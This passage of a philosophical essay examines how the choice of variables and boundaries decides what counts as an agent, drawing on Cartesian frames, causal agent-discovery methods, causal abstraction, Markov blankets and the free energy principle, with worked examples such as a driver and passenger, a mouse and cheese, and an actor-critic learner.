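In the extreme case, we treat every chance event as settled at the start and place all the results where the agent could in principle receive them. The best policy then depends on knowing how every coin will land, so nobody could match it.

In *The Agent-Environment Boundary*, Gupta suggests that the line between actions and observations can shift as an agent gains control over its environment and comes to understand it. In *Cohering Reinforcement Learning*, Harutyunyan, Dabney and Precup argue that maximising reward is not enough if working out the current state from raw experience is part of intelligent behaviour. They add a principle of coherence between agent and environment. On their view, a designer who has the environment supply ready-made states moves some of the intelligence out of the agent.

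### Two ways to divide a car

Jiang compares boundaries by what the agent can tell apart. *Cartesian Frames* (Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild, 2021) provides the mathematics for also comparing them by what the agent can do. A Cartesian frame consists of a set A of options for the agent, a set E of options for the environment, and a function that takes one option from each and returns a possible world. We can write it as a table with the agent's options as rows, the environment's as columns and the resulting worlds in the cells. If a driver chooses between the coast road and the motorway, and the weather may be rainy, cloudy or sunny, the table has two rows and three columns.

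To move the boundary, we need a world with at least three parts. Suppose our driver has a passenger who reads the map. The driver chooses to go fast or slow, the passenger chooses the motorway or the coast road, and the weather is dry or wet. That makes eight combinations. If the agent is the driver alone, the frame looks like this:

| | Motorway, dry | Motorway, wet | Coast, dry | Coast, wet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
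| Fast | On time | On time | On time | Late |
| Slow | On time | Late | Late | Late |

If the agent is the driver and passenger together, the same eight outcomes form a different table:

| | Dry | Wet |
|---|---|---|
| Fast, motorway | On time | On time |
| Fast, coast | On time | Late |
| Slow, motorway | On time | Late |
| Slow, coast | Late | Late |

The driver alone has two options, and neither guarantees that she will be on time. One of the pair's four options does. Garrabrant and colleagues quote the philosopher Richard Jeffrey, who defined an act as a proposition that an agent can make true if he pleases. By that definition, arriving on time is an act of the pair but not of the driver.

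Suppose a function f(x, y, z) gives the world that results from three choices. In one frame, the agent chooses x and the environment sets y and z. In another, the agent chooses both x and y, and the environment sets only z. Garrabrant and colleagues call the first agent a subagent of the second, as a sales department is of a company. They also define operations that move choices across the boundary in either direction. These operations give rules for converting an agent's options from one boundary to another, which is part of what the comparison between agency and velocity lacked.

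But the rules give no reason to prefer one boundary over another. If we swap the rows and columns of the second table, we get another valid frame, in which the weather is the agent and the two people are its environment. We can also split the pair's four options so that the agent chooses only whether speed and road match (fast on the motorway, slow on the coast), and its environment chooses the speed. This agent fits the definition of a subagent as well as the driver does, but nobody in the car is making that choice. To rule it out, we would have to use information that a frame doesn't include, such as what someone in the car wants or how the car works.

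### When the goal moves too

In all these cases we can move the boundary without changing the goal, but planners often can't. The systems theorist C. West Churchman wanted them to "sweep in" more and more of the world until they could see the whole system. Ulrich and Reynolds (2020), in *Critical Systems Heuristics*, think that every description of a system leaves something out, so planners should state and question their boundary judgements, which are their assumptions about what to include.

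A set of twelve questions for choosing a system's boundary includes what the system's purpose is, which conditions of success the decision maker controls, and which conditions lie outside that control. The answers to the last two draw a line much like the one between an agent and its environment. But success means achieving some purpose, so we need to know the purpose before we can draw the line. The purpose also depends on the boundary. If planners change their minds about who should benefit, they may have to revise the measure of improvement, then the resources they need, and then who should control those resources.

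Ulrich and Reynolds worked on a project in Guyana, where the government and foreign companies wanted more timber, gold and fish from a region where the Makushi people live. Suppose a planner there starts with a boundary around the logging business, so that the relevant facts are about timber. If she widens the boundary to include the Makushi, facts about fishing may become relevant. Those facts may change what she counts as an improvement, which may give her a reason to widen the boundary again.

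This is an example of Ulrich's triangle of boundaries, facts and values, which includes the circular dependence between boundary and goal. Ulrich and Reynolds also point out that we can't escape the circle by testing a description of a system against the situation itself, because any account of the situation already depends on a choice about what matters.

Ulrich and Reynolds say that it doesn't matter which question we start with, since each will lead to the others. We will then probably consider every question, but people who start in different places may still reach different answers. Two pairings of boundary and goal fitted the thermostat equally well, and someone who starts with either has no need to revise it. They would probably accept this, since they deny that anyone has the single right map.

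Ulrich (2022) treats the choice of which boundary judgements should guide action as a question of legitimacy rather than validity. He would leave that choice to democratic decisions once people can see what each claim leaves out. This advice is sensible for land use in Guyana but less helpful for a bacterium, partly because Ulrich and Reynolds treat systems as concepts that people construct, while some biologists think that a living thing makes its own boundary.

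### What survives

Moving only the boundary never changes what happens. Jiang shows that it also doesn't change the average reward of a fixed policy, measured from the usual starting conditions, because we can estimate that average by running the policy and adding up the rewards, without specifying a boundary.

Moving the boundary changes the agent's inputs, actions and options, and may change its beliefs. It can also change the optimal value function, the best policy and the best achievable reward. These last three depend on what the agent could have done instead, and the boundary affects which alternatives we consider. To say that the driver is steering towards an on-time arrival, we have to compare what she does with what she might have done in the same environment. We hold the passenger's choice of road fixed if he is part of the environment, but let it vary if he is part of the agent.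 Most claims about agency depend on such comparisons, so they are among the claims most sensitive to a change of boundary.

In the car example, the driver and passenger together can guarantee whatever the driver can guarantee alone, since she can make the same choice and he can choose either road. But they can also guarantee some outcomes that she can't guarantee alone, as the two tables show.

In three of the examples, the goal was fixed before we compared boundaries, so we could ask how well each boundary served it. Otto wanted to see an exhibition, Jiang's learner had its rewards from the start, and we judged the car by whether it arrived on time. The thermostat is harder because changing the boundary also changed which goal fitted.

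## How the choice of variables makes agents appear or disappear

Someone has to choose the variables before anyone can draw a boundary. Every boundary we drew in the car example divided the same three variables: speed, road and weather. We left out the tyre pressure, the driver's pulse and the colour of the paint.

### Ashby's pendulum and Goodman's emeralds

In the 1950s W. Ross Ashby, an English psychiatrist who helped found cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), defined a system as a list of variables that an investigator chooses. He thought we can't define a system by pointing at an object, because an object has endless variables and each selection of them is a different system. A pendulum, for example, has a length, position, mass, temperature, electrical conductivity and coating of bacteria.

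Ashby's test for a good list of variables is that the same state should always lead to the same next state. Suppose we pull a 40-centimetre pendulum 30 degrees to one side, let it go and record its angle every quarter of a second. The readings are 30, 10 and −24. If we then release it from 10 degrees, the next reading is 3 rather than −24. Angle alone fails the test, and adding the mass of the bob doesn't help. Adding the angular velocity does, because the pendulum was moving as it passed 10 degrees in the first run and was at rest there in the second.

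The pendulum's motion therefore rules out some lists of variables but leaves more than one. The current angle and the angle a quarter of a second ago would predict the swing just as well, and someone studying rust on the bob would need different variables altogether. Ashby accepted that investigators choose facts relevant to an interest they already have.

The philosopher Nelson Goodman showed in 1955 that we can't choose our categories from evidence alone either. He called a thing "grue" if someone has examined it before a certain future date and it is green, or if nobody has and it is blue. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, so the observations fit "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well, though the two predict different colors for emeralds first examined after the date. We can't dismiss "grue" for mentioning a date, because someone who grew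 up with "grue" and its counterpart "bleen" would need a date to define "green". Goodman proposed relying on the terms that people have long used to make successful predictions, which makes the choice depend on our history rather than on emeralds.

### Agents as things that would adapt

Once we have a list of variables, we might be able to find the agents in it by experiment. In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) propose a causal definition of an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions affected the world differently. A firm, for example, would change its prices if its customers became more sensitive to price. A rock that is the right size to block a pipe isn't an agent, because it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider.

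The main example is a mouse on the middle of three squares. It can head left or right, but the squares are icy, and with probability 0.25 it slips to the side it didn't choose. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left. If the mouse heads right, its chance of getting the cheese is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, and if it heads left the chance is 0.3. If the experimenter changes the odds so that the cheese is on the right only one time in ten, the two figures swap, and a mouse that has learned about the change will head left. It should also head left if the cheese stays mostly on the right but the ice gets so bad that the mouse slips three times in four.

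To represent changes like these, Kenton and colleagues give each ordinary variable a *mechanism variable*, which specifies how the ordinary variable depends on its causes. The ordinary variables here are the mouse's choice, its final position and whether it gets the cheese. Their mechanisms are, respectively, the mouse's policy, the chance of slipping and the odds on where the cheese is. Pushing the mouse to the left on a single run changes an ordinary variable, and the mouse has no opportunity to adapt. If we instead move the cheese for every run, we change a mechanism, and the mouse can learn about the change from repeated trials.

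The procedure for finding agents then goes like this:

1. Hold everything fixed except two variables, vary one of them and see whether the other changes. Do this for every pair, mechanisms included.
2. Whenever one mechanism responds to another, cut the downstream effects of the variable whose mechanism we changed. If the response continues, that variable matters for its own sake. The mouse passes this check for the cheese but not for the ice, because it has no reason to care about slipping once its position makes no difference to whether it eats.
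3. Cut the downstream effects of the variable that responded. If the response now stops, the variable was responding for the sake of those effects. A mouse whose movements affected nothing would have no reason to change its policy.
4. Where a response passes both checks, label the responding variable a decision and the variable it responds to a utility. Decisions and utilities that are linked in this way belong to one agent.

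This matters for the circular argument because the same experiments reveal both the decisions and the goal, so nobody has to supply one to find the other. If the procedure works, we can identify the goal and the boundary without assuming either first, and we only have to choose the list of variables.

Kenton and colleagues prove that, under five assumptions, the procedure correctly recovers the decisions and utilities that the mathematical model already contains. The assumptions include that agents always choose the best policy available and that only decisions respond to other mechanisms in the way that steps 2 and 3 check for. This proof would satisfy a methodist, but someone who doubted that the definition captures agency would learn only that the procedure applies the definition correctly.

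The definition also changes how our thermostat is classified. If someone rewired the heater so that it cooled the room, the control box would still switch it on whenever the room got cold, so the thermostat alone is not an agent. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about such a heater, so the thermostat together with the process that created it does count as an agent. Similarly, Kenton and colleagues count the training of a reinforcement learning program as an agent, but generally not the finished program, whose policy no longer changes.

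### Three models of a thermometer

Kenton and colleagues use a thermometer to show how the results of their procedure depend on the choice of variables. A designer plans the thermometer in a blueprint, and the thermometer then gives correct or incorrect readings. Three people model this same process with different variables, and the procedure gives each of them a different result.

| Variables in the model | Decision | What the decision is for |
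|---|---|---|
| Blueprint, thermometer, correctness of the reading | Blueprint | A correct reading |
| Thermometer, correctness of the reading | Thermometer | A correct reading |
| Blueprint, thermometer | Blueprint | A particular kind of thermometer |

In general, if we omit the variable that an agent really cares about, the procedure will label that variable's causes as the utility. If we omit the real decision, it will label the decision's effects as the decision. They conclude that "what is a decision or a utility node is frame-dependent."

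This relativity is fairly mild, since all three results could be true together. The designer chose a blueprint to get a certain thermometer, and wanted that thermometer to get correct readings. Each model covers part of this process, and the full model explains why the other two give the results they do. The thermometer's mechanism also differs between models. It describes how workers turn a blueprint into a thermometer if the model includes the blueprint, and the whole production process, including the designer, if it doesn't.

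A poorer list of variables can make an agent disappear, though. The procedure can detect the mouse's decision only if the model includes the cheese or something on the causal path to it. If we record only the time of day and the direction in which the mouse sets off, we will find no agent. Ashby's investigator also had too few variables when she described the pendulum with only one, but her predictions failed, so she could see that something was missing. Someone with a poor list of variables for the mouse may get no such warning and conclude only that the mouse tends to go right.

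### The same mouse with no agent

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) makes a more serious objection. Two of its authors, Matt MacDermott and Tom Everitt, had also worked on *Discovering Agents*. The objection uses the example of a mouse that observes whether the cheese is to its left or right and then moves. We can model this situation with or without mechanism variables, and MacDermott and colleagues regard the two versions as essentially the same causal model. But the procedure in *Discovering Agents* finds an agent only in the version with mechanism variables. MacDermott and colleagues add that the earlier paper never defines what makes a variable a mechanism.

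One possible reply is that mechanism variables add information. Kenton and colleagues give the example of a system that recommends content and tries to maximise the clicks predicted by a model of the user. An ordinary diagram of this system doesn't show how its builders obtained the user model. If they fitted it to past clicks, a change in how people react to recommendations will change the model's predictions, and so what the system recommends. On that reading, the system is influencing its users in a goal-directed way, although an earlier analysis of the ordinary diagram had found no incentive to do so. By the same reasoning, the mouse model without mechanism variables leaves out what the mouse would do if the odds changed.

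This answers part of the objection. The two models of the mouse differ in what they record about possible experiments, even if they describe the same runs. But we still need to know which variables to label as mechanisms. The best guidance available is that a mechanism stays fixed over many trials, so that an agent can learn about it.

That guidance depends on what we count as a trial. Suppose the experimenter moves the cheese to a random side every Monday, and the mouse has always found the new side by Tuesday. If a trial is a single run, this week's side is a mechanism, and the mouse changes its policy in response to it. But if a trial is a whole week, this week's side is an ordinary variable, and the mouse follows one fixed policy of trying both sides on Monday and then sticking with whichever had the cheese. The same difficulty arose with the relay controller, which looked adaptive or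 not depending on which control policies the engineer had listed.

MacDermott and colleagues score how well a goal predicts a system's behaviour. Their approach avoids mechanism variables, but they acknowledge that the score is "highly dependent on which variables we choose", so it still requires choosing variables. Their objection shows that methods with mechanism variables require a further choice, which is how to sort the variables into mechanisms and ordinary variables.

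### One agent or two?

Changing the variables can also change the number of agents. An *actor-critic* learning program has two parts. The critic predicts the reward that each possible action will bring, and the actor takes the action with the highest predicted reward.

Suppose the program can pull one of two levers. The left lever opens a box with probability 0.2 and the right lever opens it with probability 0.7. An open box gives a reward with probability 0.9 and a shut box with probability 0.1. An accurate critic scores the left lever at 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.26 and the right lever at 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.66, so the actor pulls the right lever.

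If we swap the payments so that the shut box usually pays, the critic changes its scores to 0.74 and 0.34, and the actor switches to the left lever. But if we swap the payments and hold the scores at their old values, the actor keeps pulling the right lever, because it responds to the scores and only the critic responds to the box. Kenton and colleagues therefore find two agents, neither of which has the reward itself as its goal. The actor's utility is the score of its chosen action, and the critic's utility depends on how closely that score matches the reward.

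If we remove the scores from the list and keep only the lever, the box and the reward, we find a single agent whose goal is the reward. Kenton and colleagues say this description is also accurate, but less detailed. They also consider a model that seems reasonable, in which the critic is the only agent and the actor is just part of the machinery. A standard analysis of that model implies that the program isn't trying to influence the box or the reward, which is plainly wrong, so it matters which models we accept.

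### When a merged description is legitimate

Kenton and colleagues gave no argument for accepting the single-agent description. Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026), in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, supply one using *causal abstraction*, a theory of when a simple causal model is faithful to a more detailed one. We first say which detailed variables correspond to each simple variable. We then need a rule τ that translates the values of the detailed variables V into values of the simple variables V*, and a rule ω that translates each change y to the detailed mechanisms into a change to the simple ones. The simple model is a valid abstraction if, for every change that ω covers,

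P(τ(V)) in the detailed model after y = P(V*) in the simple model after ω(y)

In other words, we get the same probabilities whether we make the change in the detailed model and then simplify the outcome, or simplify the change and make it in the simple model. The abstraction is *strong* if every possible change to the simple model corresponds to some change in the detailed one.

In the detailed model of the levers, the critic calculates the expected reward for each lever and the actor picks the lever with the higher score. In the simple model, one agent picks the lever with the higher expected reward. The two calculations use the same formula, so both models predict the same choice whatever we do to the box or the payments. Jørgensen and colleagues prove that the simple model is a strong abstraction and that its single agent maximises the reward.

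The proof covers only the changes that ω translates. If an engineer freezes the scores at 0.26 and 0.66 and then swaps the payments, the program will go on pulling the right lever, whereas a reward-maximising agent would switch. The simple model has no variable for the critic, so it can't represent freezing the scores and isn't refuted by the result. Describing the system as a single agent is therefore legitimate for someone who will only ever change the box, but poor for someone who may tamper with the critic.

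Jørgensen and colleagues call something an agent if it responds rationally to some utility function in every situation. By itself, this definition makes everything an agent. If we give the rock a utility function that assigns the same number to every outcome, whatever it does is optimal. This description is never wrong, but it doesn't help us predict what the rock will do. They therefore define a *non-trivial* agent as one whose policy differs between at least two settings of the other mechanisms, which excludes the rock.

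Read literally, this definition still counts some odd cases as agents. Suppose a gate's hinge gets stiffer when the climate becomes wetter. How it responds to a push then depends on another mechanism, and with a utility function that ranks all outcomes equally, the hinge would qualify as a non-trivial agent. Step 3 of the earlier procedure would exclude it, because the hinge would go on rusting even if its movement had no effect on anything, so both approaches seem necessary here.

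Jørgensen and colleagues also prove that merging parts of a model cannot create a non-trivial agent if none of those parts ever changes its policy in response to other mechanisms. The result assumes that the simple model is a strong abstraction and that it keeps every distinction among the inputs to the merged whole. It leaves open whether parts that do respond, but are not agents in any interesting sense, could add up to an agent.

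The condition about inputs is needed because coarse variables can make a fixed rule look flexible. Suppose a thermostat turns on its heater below 20 degrees, but we record any room temperature from 17 to 23 only as "cool". If cool days are mostly at 18 degrees one year and mostly at 22 the next, the heater will usually be on when the room is cool in the first year and off in the second. The thermostat will seem to have changed its policy, although only the mix of temperatures recorded as "cool" has changed.

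### Shared goals and voting countries

Jørgensen and colleagues show with an example that two agents with the same goal don't always form a single agent. Two players each choose 0 or 1. Both receive a payoff of 1 if they both choose 0, a payoff of 2 if they both choose 1, and nothing otherwise. A single agent in control of both choices would always choose 1 for both. But if each player makes the best response to the other, they may also settle on 0 and 0, since neither can gain by switching alone. So the single-agent model is not a valid abstraction of the pair. It becomes valid if each player assumes that the other will respond to its choice, because both will then choose 1.

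Kenton and colleagues report that their own procedure fails in a related way. When a human and a robot assistant share one utility, the procedure assigns all their decisions to one agent. They call this result incorrect and hope to fix it in later work. They can call it incorrect only because they already take the human and the robot to be two agents, which is how a particularist would correct a test. A methodist would have to consider whether the pair is one agent.

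In practice, a merged description may fit approximately. Jørgensen and colleagues measured how well it fits in a simulation of five countries with 1,000 citizens between them, each of which sets its pollution level by a vote. A citizen's utility is

aq − bq² − dQ²

where q is the pollution of the citizen's own country, Q is the world total, and a, b and d vary from person to person. The researchers simulated policies such as taxes or advocacy that reduced how much individual citizens gained from pollution. They then tested whether they could predict each country's new pollution level by treating the country as one agent with a utility of the same form. They trained a neural network on 1,000 such changes to translate changes in the citizens into changes in the country's utility, and tested it on 500 more.

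They compared three ways of voting. In the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves system, payments give citizens a reason to report their preferences honestly, and the country does whatever is best for its citizens in total. In median voting, it adopts the middle vote. In the random dictator system, it follows one citizen chosen at random. The baseline in the table is the error from predicting that the changes would make no difference. The errors are totals across the five countries.

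| Voting system | Error when countries are agents | Baseline error | Reduction in error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vickrey-Clarke-Groves | 0.062 | 1.254 | 95.0% |
| Median voting | 0.142 | 1.248 | 88.6% |
| Random dictator | 5.077 | 4.645 | −9.3% |

The top row is mainly a check that the method works. Adding up utilities of this form gives a total of the same form, so the country was bound to behave exactly like a single agent. The result for median voting is more informative, because nothing in the set-up guaranteed it. The failure under the random dictator is harder to interpret. After each draw, the country does act on one coherent set of preferences, the dictator's. The model failed because nobody could predict from the whole population's preferences who would be drawn.

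### Whether the world narrows the choice

These results support one reply to the worry that agency depends on an arbitrary choice of variables: only some groupings preserve causal relations. We can't merge the two players who may settle on 0 and 0, and treating countries as agents predicted well under two voting systems but badly under the third. The philosopher of science James Woodward makes a similar point about variable choice in general. Total cholesterol, for example, is a poor variable for studying heart disease because it combines two kinds of cholesterol, one associated with higher risk and the other with lower. The effect of raising total cholesterol therefore depends on which kind we raise. Woodward recommends variables that we can change separately and with unambiguous effects.

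However, several groupings often pass the test. The actor and critic form one agent at one level of description and two at another, and both models are correct about the changes they cover. The test also depends on the translation rules, ω, which Jørgensen and colleagues leave almost unrestricted in their definition because they think any further restrictions should come from the context. This allows variables like Goodman's. For example, we could replace a room's temperature with a quantity that equals the temperature before noon and has the opposite sign after noon. If we know the time, we can translate between the two without losing anything, so the strange variable passes any test of causal accuracy. We reject it because it makes everything more complicated to state. Woodward defends his rules as good means for people who want to know what would happen if they intervened, which makes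 the rules relative to an aim, though a very common one.

Another reply is that different learners may converge on the same variables independently. AI alignment researcher John Wentworth calls this the natural abstraction hypothesis. He suggests that most details of a physical system make no difference far away from it, and that a wide range of minds will learn to use roughly the same short summary of the details that do. The air in a room contains an enormous number of molecules, but someone in the hallway can predict almost everything that matters to her from its temperature and pressure. If the hypothesis is right, nobody would naturally arrive at "grue" or at our reversible temperature.

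Some of the evidence suggests that separate observers divide the world in similar ways. The biologist Ernst Mayr reported that a community in the mountains of New Guinea had 136 names for the 137 bird species he distinguished there. In 2020 Chris Olah and colleagues found curve detectors in several separately trained image-recognition networks. In 2024 Minyoung Huh and colleagues found that more capable language and vision models tend to represent things in more similar ways. However, the similarity between the two kinds of model reached only 0.16 on a measure with a maximum of 1, and the researchers were unsure whether this was strong or weak agreement.

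These learners were not very independent of one another, though. Mayr and the people he lived with had the same kind of eyes and brain, and the networks learned from pictures and text that people had made and selected. A better test would compare learners with different senses, training and needs. It would also have to check whether they agree about agents in particular, since learners could agree about birds and curves and still disagree about whether a firm is an agent.

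Even complete convergence might leave us with more than one description. People naturally think about both employees and the companies they work for, and a learner from elsewhere might well do the same. It would then agree with us about which agents there are at each level, but we would still have to say which level we meant.

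## Whether statistics can find the boundary without a chooser

The circularity depends on the assumption that people usually choose a system's boundary by asking what the system is for. Several researchers have tried to break the circle by deriving the boundary from how variables depend on one another. Most of these attempts use Markov blankets, which the computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced in the 1980s to simplify probability calculations.

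### Five people and a whisper

A Markov blanket is a set of variables that, once known, makes the inside and the outside statistically independent. In symbols,

p(inside, outside | blanket) = p(inside | blanket) p(outside | blanket)

where the vertical bar means "given". Once we know the blanket, learning about the inside tells us nothing more about the outside.

Suppose five people stand in a line and whisper a yes-or-no answer from one to the next, and each listener mishears one time in ten. The chance that the fourth person hears "yes" is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82 if the second person heard "yes", and 0.18 if the second person heard "no". But if we know that the third person heard "yes", the chance for the fourth is 0.9 whatever the second person heard. So the third person is a Markov blanket between the first two people and the last two.

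The same line has plenty of other blankets:

| Inside | Blanket | Outside |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 3, 4, 5 |
| 1, 2 | 3 | 4, 5 |
| 3 | 2, 4 | 1, 5 |
| 2, 3 | 1, 4 | 5 |

Thirty-six labellings of the five people satisfy the formula and leave at least one person inside and one outside. Each labelling still satisfies the formula if we swap the inside and the outside, so we can't use the formula to determine which side is the agent.

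Pearl's rule for finding the smallest blanket around a variable in a network of causes is to take the variable's direct causes, its direct effects and any other direct causes of those effects. In *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets*, Bruineberg, Dolega and colleagues apply this rule to a network of 20 variables and get different blankets when they start from two neighbouring variables. They conclude that we must decide what is inside a blanket before we can find it.

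Real systems are rarely as tidy as the line of whisperers. Suppose the fourth person overhears the second 5 per cent of the time and goes by that instead. If the third person heard "yes", the fourth now hears "yes" with probability 0.905 if the second person heard "yes" and 0.855 if the second heard "no". Strictly speaking, the third person is no longer a blanket. To call the third person roughly a blanket, we have to decide how much dependence to ignore.

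### From a blanket to a thing that seems to infer

The neuroscientist Karl Friston has built a much more ambitious theory on Markov blankets, called the free energy principle. Van Es and Kirchhoff (2021), in *Between pebbles and organisms*, set out its reasoning, which goes roughly like this:

1. Anything that exists differs from its surroundings, so a Markov blanket separates its internal states from external ones. The blanket contains sensory states, through which the outside affects the inside, and active states, through which the inside affects the outside.
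2. A thing lasts only while its states stay within certain bounds, as a person's body temperature stays near 37 degrees. Over time, we will therefore find it mostly in a limited range of states, which we can call its probable states.
3. The *surprise* of a sensory state s is −ln p(s), where p(s) is how probable that state is for that kind of thing. If a fish is in water 99 per cent of the time, being in water has a surprise of about 0.01 and being on land has a surprise of about 4.6. A fish that lasts keeps its average surprise low.
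4. To calculate surprise directly, we would have to consider every possible cause of each sensory state. *Free energy* is easier to calculate and is never lower than surprise. It equals −ln p(s) + D, where D measures the gap between the correct probabilities of the outside causes and the probabilities that the internal states encode. D is never negative, so anything that keeps free energy low also keeps surprise low.
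5. Statisticians minimise this same quantity when they approximate Bayesian inference, the updating of beliefs in light of evidence. So a thing that lasts will look as if it is inferring the causes of its sensations and acting to keep those sensations as expected.

The words "look as if" matter in the last step. This theory's account of perception and action is called *active inference*. *Active Inference for Physical AI Agents* (2026) develops it for engineers, but even there, reading the internal states as beliefs about the outside is "not forced by the dynamics themselves".

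The second step also leaves open what keeps a thing within its bounds. In Van Es and Kirchhoff's example of an egg-and-spoon race, the egg is the inside, the spoon's effects on it are the sensory states, and the runner is part of the environment. The egg stays within its bounds to the finish, so it satisfies the first three steps even though the runner does all the balancing.

### The pebble

A pebble has an inside and a surface, and it may stay intact for millions of years. By the reasoning above, it too seems to keep its surprise low and to infer the causes of what happens to it. Van Es and Kirchhoff call this the pebble challenge. Friston and Klaas Stephan anticipated it in 2007, when they asked how a plant differs from a stone. They answered that the plant exchanges matter and energy with its environment and stays far from equilibrium, while the stone is largely at equilibrium.

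Van Es and Kirchhoff aren't satisfied with this, because stones also exchange energy with their surroundings, for instance by releasing heat. They would also require autonomy, an idea they take from writers who think a living thing produces and maintains itself. This may well exclude the pebble, but then autonomy separates the pebble from the plant, rather than the blanket.

As with the marble in the bowl, we can either treat the pebble as a counterexample or accept it as a very simple agent. Kirchhoff, Parr and colleagues (2018) come close to accepting it in *The Markov blankets of life*. They write that we can think of any system with a Markov blanket as a rudimentary agent gathering evidence for its own existence, though they too propose that autonomy distinguishes living systems. Accepting the pebble is consistent, but it would make "agent" mean little more than "thing that lasts".

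### Blankets on the map and blankets in the world

Bruineberg and colleagues think writers on the free energy principle have confused two ideas. A *Pearl blanket* is part of a model, such as a network that a scientist draws to calculate probabilities, while a *Friston blanket* would be a real boundary in the world, like a cell membrane. Statisticians have used Pearl blankets successfully for decades, but that gives us no reason to believe Friston blankets exist.

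One of their main examples is a simulation Friston published in 2013, in which particles drift through a fluid and affect one another at short range until they clump together. Friston recorded which particles affected which others electrochemically, took the eight most densely connected particles as the inside and used Pearl's rule to find their blanket. The blanket particles formed a ring around the eight, much like a membrane. However, Friston chose the number of internal particles himself, and he ignored the simulation's Newtonian forces. We would also expect a ring around almost any dense cluster, since the particles mostly affect their near neighbours.

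Their other example is the knee-jerk reflex. A doctor taps a patient's knee with a hammer, which activates neurons in the spinal cord and makes the leg kick. A command from the patient's brain can activate the same neurons. If we take the brain's command as the inside, Pearl's rule puts the spinal neurons in the blanket, because the command affects them. It also adds the doctor's hammer, which affects them too, so the hammer becomes part of the patient's boundary. Starting from the spinal neurons has the same problem, because the blanket then includes the leg's movement and anything else that might move the leg, such as a kick from a passer-by.

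A more detailed network would remove the hammer from the blanket, because the hammer hits a tendon, which stretches a muscle, which sends a signal to the spine. We can nearly always add a closer cause, down to the chemicals at the last synapse, and each one moves the boundary inward. The blanket's location therefore depends on which variables we choose.

Bruineberg and colleagues also point out that some researchers switch between the two ideas. In a 2019 paper, Maxwell Ramstead and co-authors described "letting the biological systems carve out their own boundaries", but later in the same paper they wrote about "placing our Markov blanket around Homo sapiens", which would mean that the researchers choose the boundary. Bruineberg and colleagues allow that real boundaries of this kind may exist, but they think this claim needs philosophical premises that the mathematics does not supply.

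Their article appeared in *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* in 2022 with 35 commentaries. In one of them, *The empire strikes back*, Ramstead (2021) replies that both kinds of blanket are the same mathematical object in different settings, a fixed network in one case and a system that changes over time in the other. He compares this to the number 1, which has no numbers between it and 2 in the whole numbers but infinitely many in the real numbers. This is a fair point about the mathematics, but it doesn't answer what we can learn about the world from a blanket in a model.

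In his other reply, which concedes more, Ramstead treats the free energy principle as a source of useful models rather than a claim about what exists. He says that we can compare models of a boundary by Bayesian model evidence, a score that rises with fit to the data and falls with needless complexity. We could then use data to help decide where the boundary goes, but only by comparing models that somebody had proposed, using measurements that somebody had taken.

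The other commentators also disagreed with one another. Kiefer and Hohwy, in *Bayesian realism and structural representation*, defend a more realist view of blankets. *The emperor has no blanket!* (2022) goes further than Bruineberg and colleagues, arguing that Friston blankets would not serve the purposes people want them for even if we accepted them. Another commentary argues that we shouldn't expect a general theory of agents to provide a single boundary, and that a theory can rely on extra assumptions without being arbitrary.

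### Many boundaries at once

Andy Clark, one of the two philosophers who described Otto and his notebook, had argued before this debate that agents have more than one boundary. The philosopher Jakob Hohwy had claimed that the mind's blanket lies at the sense organs on one side and mainly at the spinal cord on the other, so that the mind has to infer everything beyond them. Clark answers in *How to Knit Your Own Markov Blanket* that living agents have many blankets, some nested inside others, and that blankets can change over time, so we should expect "neither a unique nor a stationary boundary".

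Clark mentions an experiment by Havas and colleagues, who used Botox to stiffen people's faces and found that this slowed their reading of emotional sentences. A later study found that people processed such language faster when a gel increased the feedback from their faces. These results give us a reason to include the face when we explain how people read emotional sentences, but we may not need it to explain how they recall a telephone number.

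Other supporters of the free energy principle agree that there are many blankets. *From cognitivism to autopoiesis* describes the boundaries of a blanket as "essentially relative and variable", with blankets inside the brain, another between brain and body, and still larger ones beyond. These boundaries could all still be real. A surveyor can accurately measure each of a hill's many contour lines, but none of them marks where the hill begins. Clark likewise thinks that the boundary a theorist stresses reflects what the theorist wants to explain.

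### Scoring the candidates

If a system has too many possible boundaries, we could give each candidate a score and keep the best. In 2020 David Krakauer and colleagues proposed that an individual is something that carries information from its past into its future. They measure this in bits of mutual information, the amount by which knowing one thing reduces our uncertainty about another. For a candidate system S in an environment E, two of their measures are

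I(S now; S next) and I(S now; S next | E now)

Krakauer and colleagues associate organisms with how well a candidate's present state predicts its next one. They associate colonies with how much the candidate's present state adds to that prediction once we know the state of the environment.

The two measures can rank things in opposite orders. Suppose a weathervane points either north or south and lags an hour behind the wind, which has a 10% chance of reversing each hour. The vane's present direction gives us about 0.53 bits of information about its direction an hour later, but it adds nothing if we already know the wind's present direction. Now suppose there is a 50% chance each minute that somebody presses the switch of a stairwell light. The light's present state gives us no information about its state a minute later unless we also know whether somebody presses the switch, in which case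 it gives us one bit.

So the vane is the better individual by the first measure, and the light is by the second. The result also depends on the length of a step. If we check the vane once a day instead of once an hour, its present direction is almost useless for predicting its next one. Krakauer and colleagues would probably not mind that the measures disagree, because they present them as measures of different forms of individuality. But someone looking for a single boundary would have to choose which form to use.

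Integrated information theory, the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi's theory of consciousness, uses a different score. To score a set of units, we divide it in two and replace the influences across the cut with random noise. We then measure how much less well the set's present state specifies its past and future. The set's integrated information is the loss caused by the least damaging cut. If several sets overlap, only the one with the highest score counts, and its edge is the *causal border*.

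Suppose Ann and Bob each repeat the last word the other said, and Carol repeats Ann's last word. Cutting the influence in either direction between Ann and Bob loses something, so the pair scores above zero. Carol influences neither of them, so a cut that removes only influence from her to the pair loses nothing. The trio therefore scores zero, and the boundary falls around Ann and Bob.

This method gives a single definite answer, whereas Markov blankets give many. But someone must first supply the units, their possible states and the probability of every change from one state to another. The rule that only the highest score counts is also a postulate of the theory, based on a claim about consciousness, and people looking for agents may have no reason to accept it.

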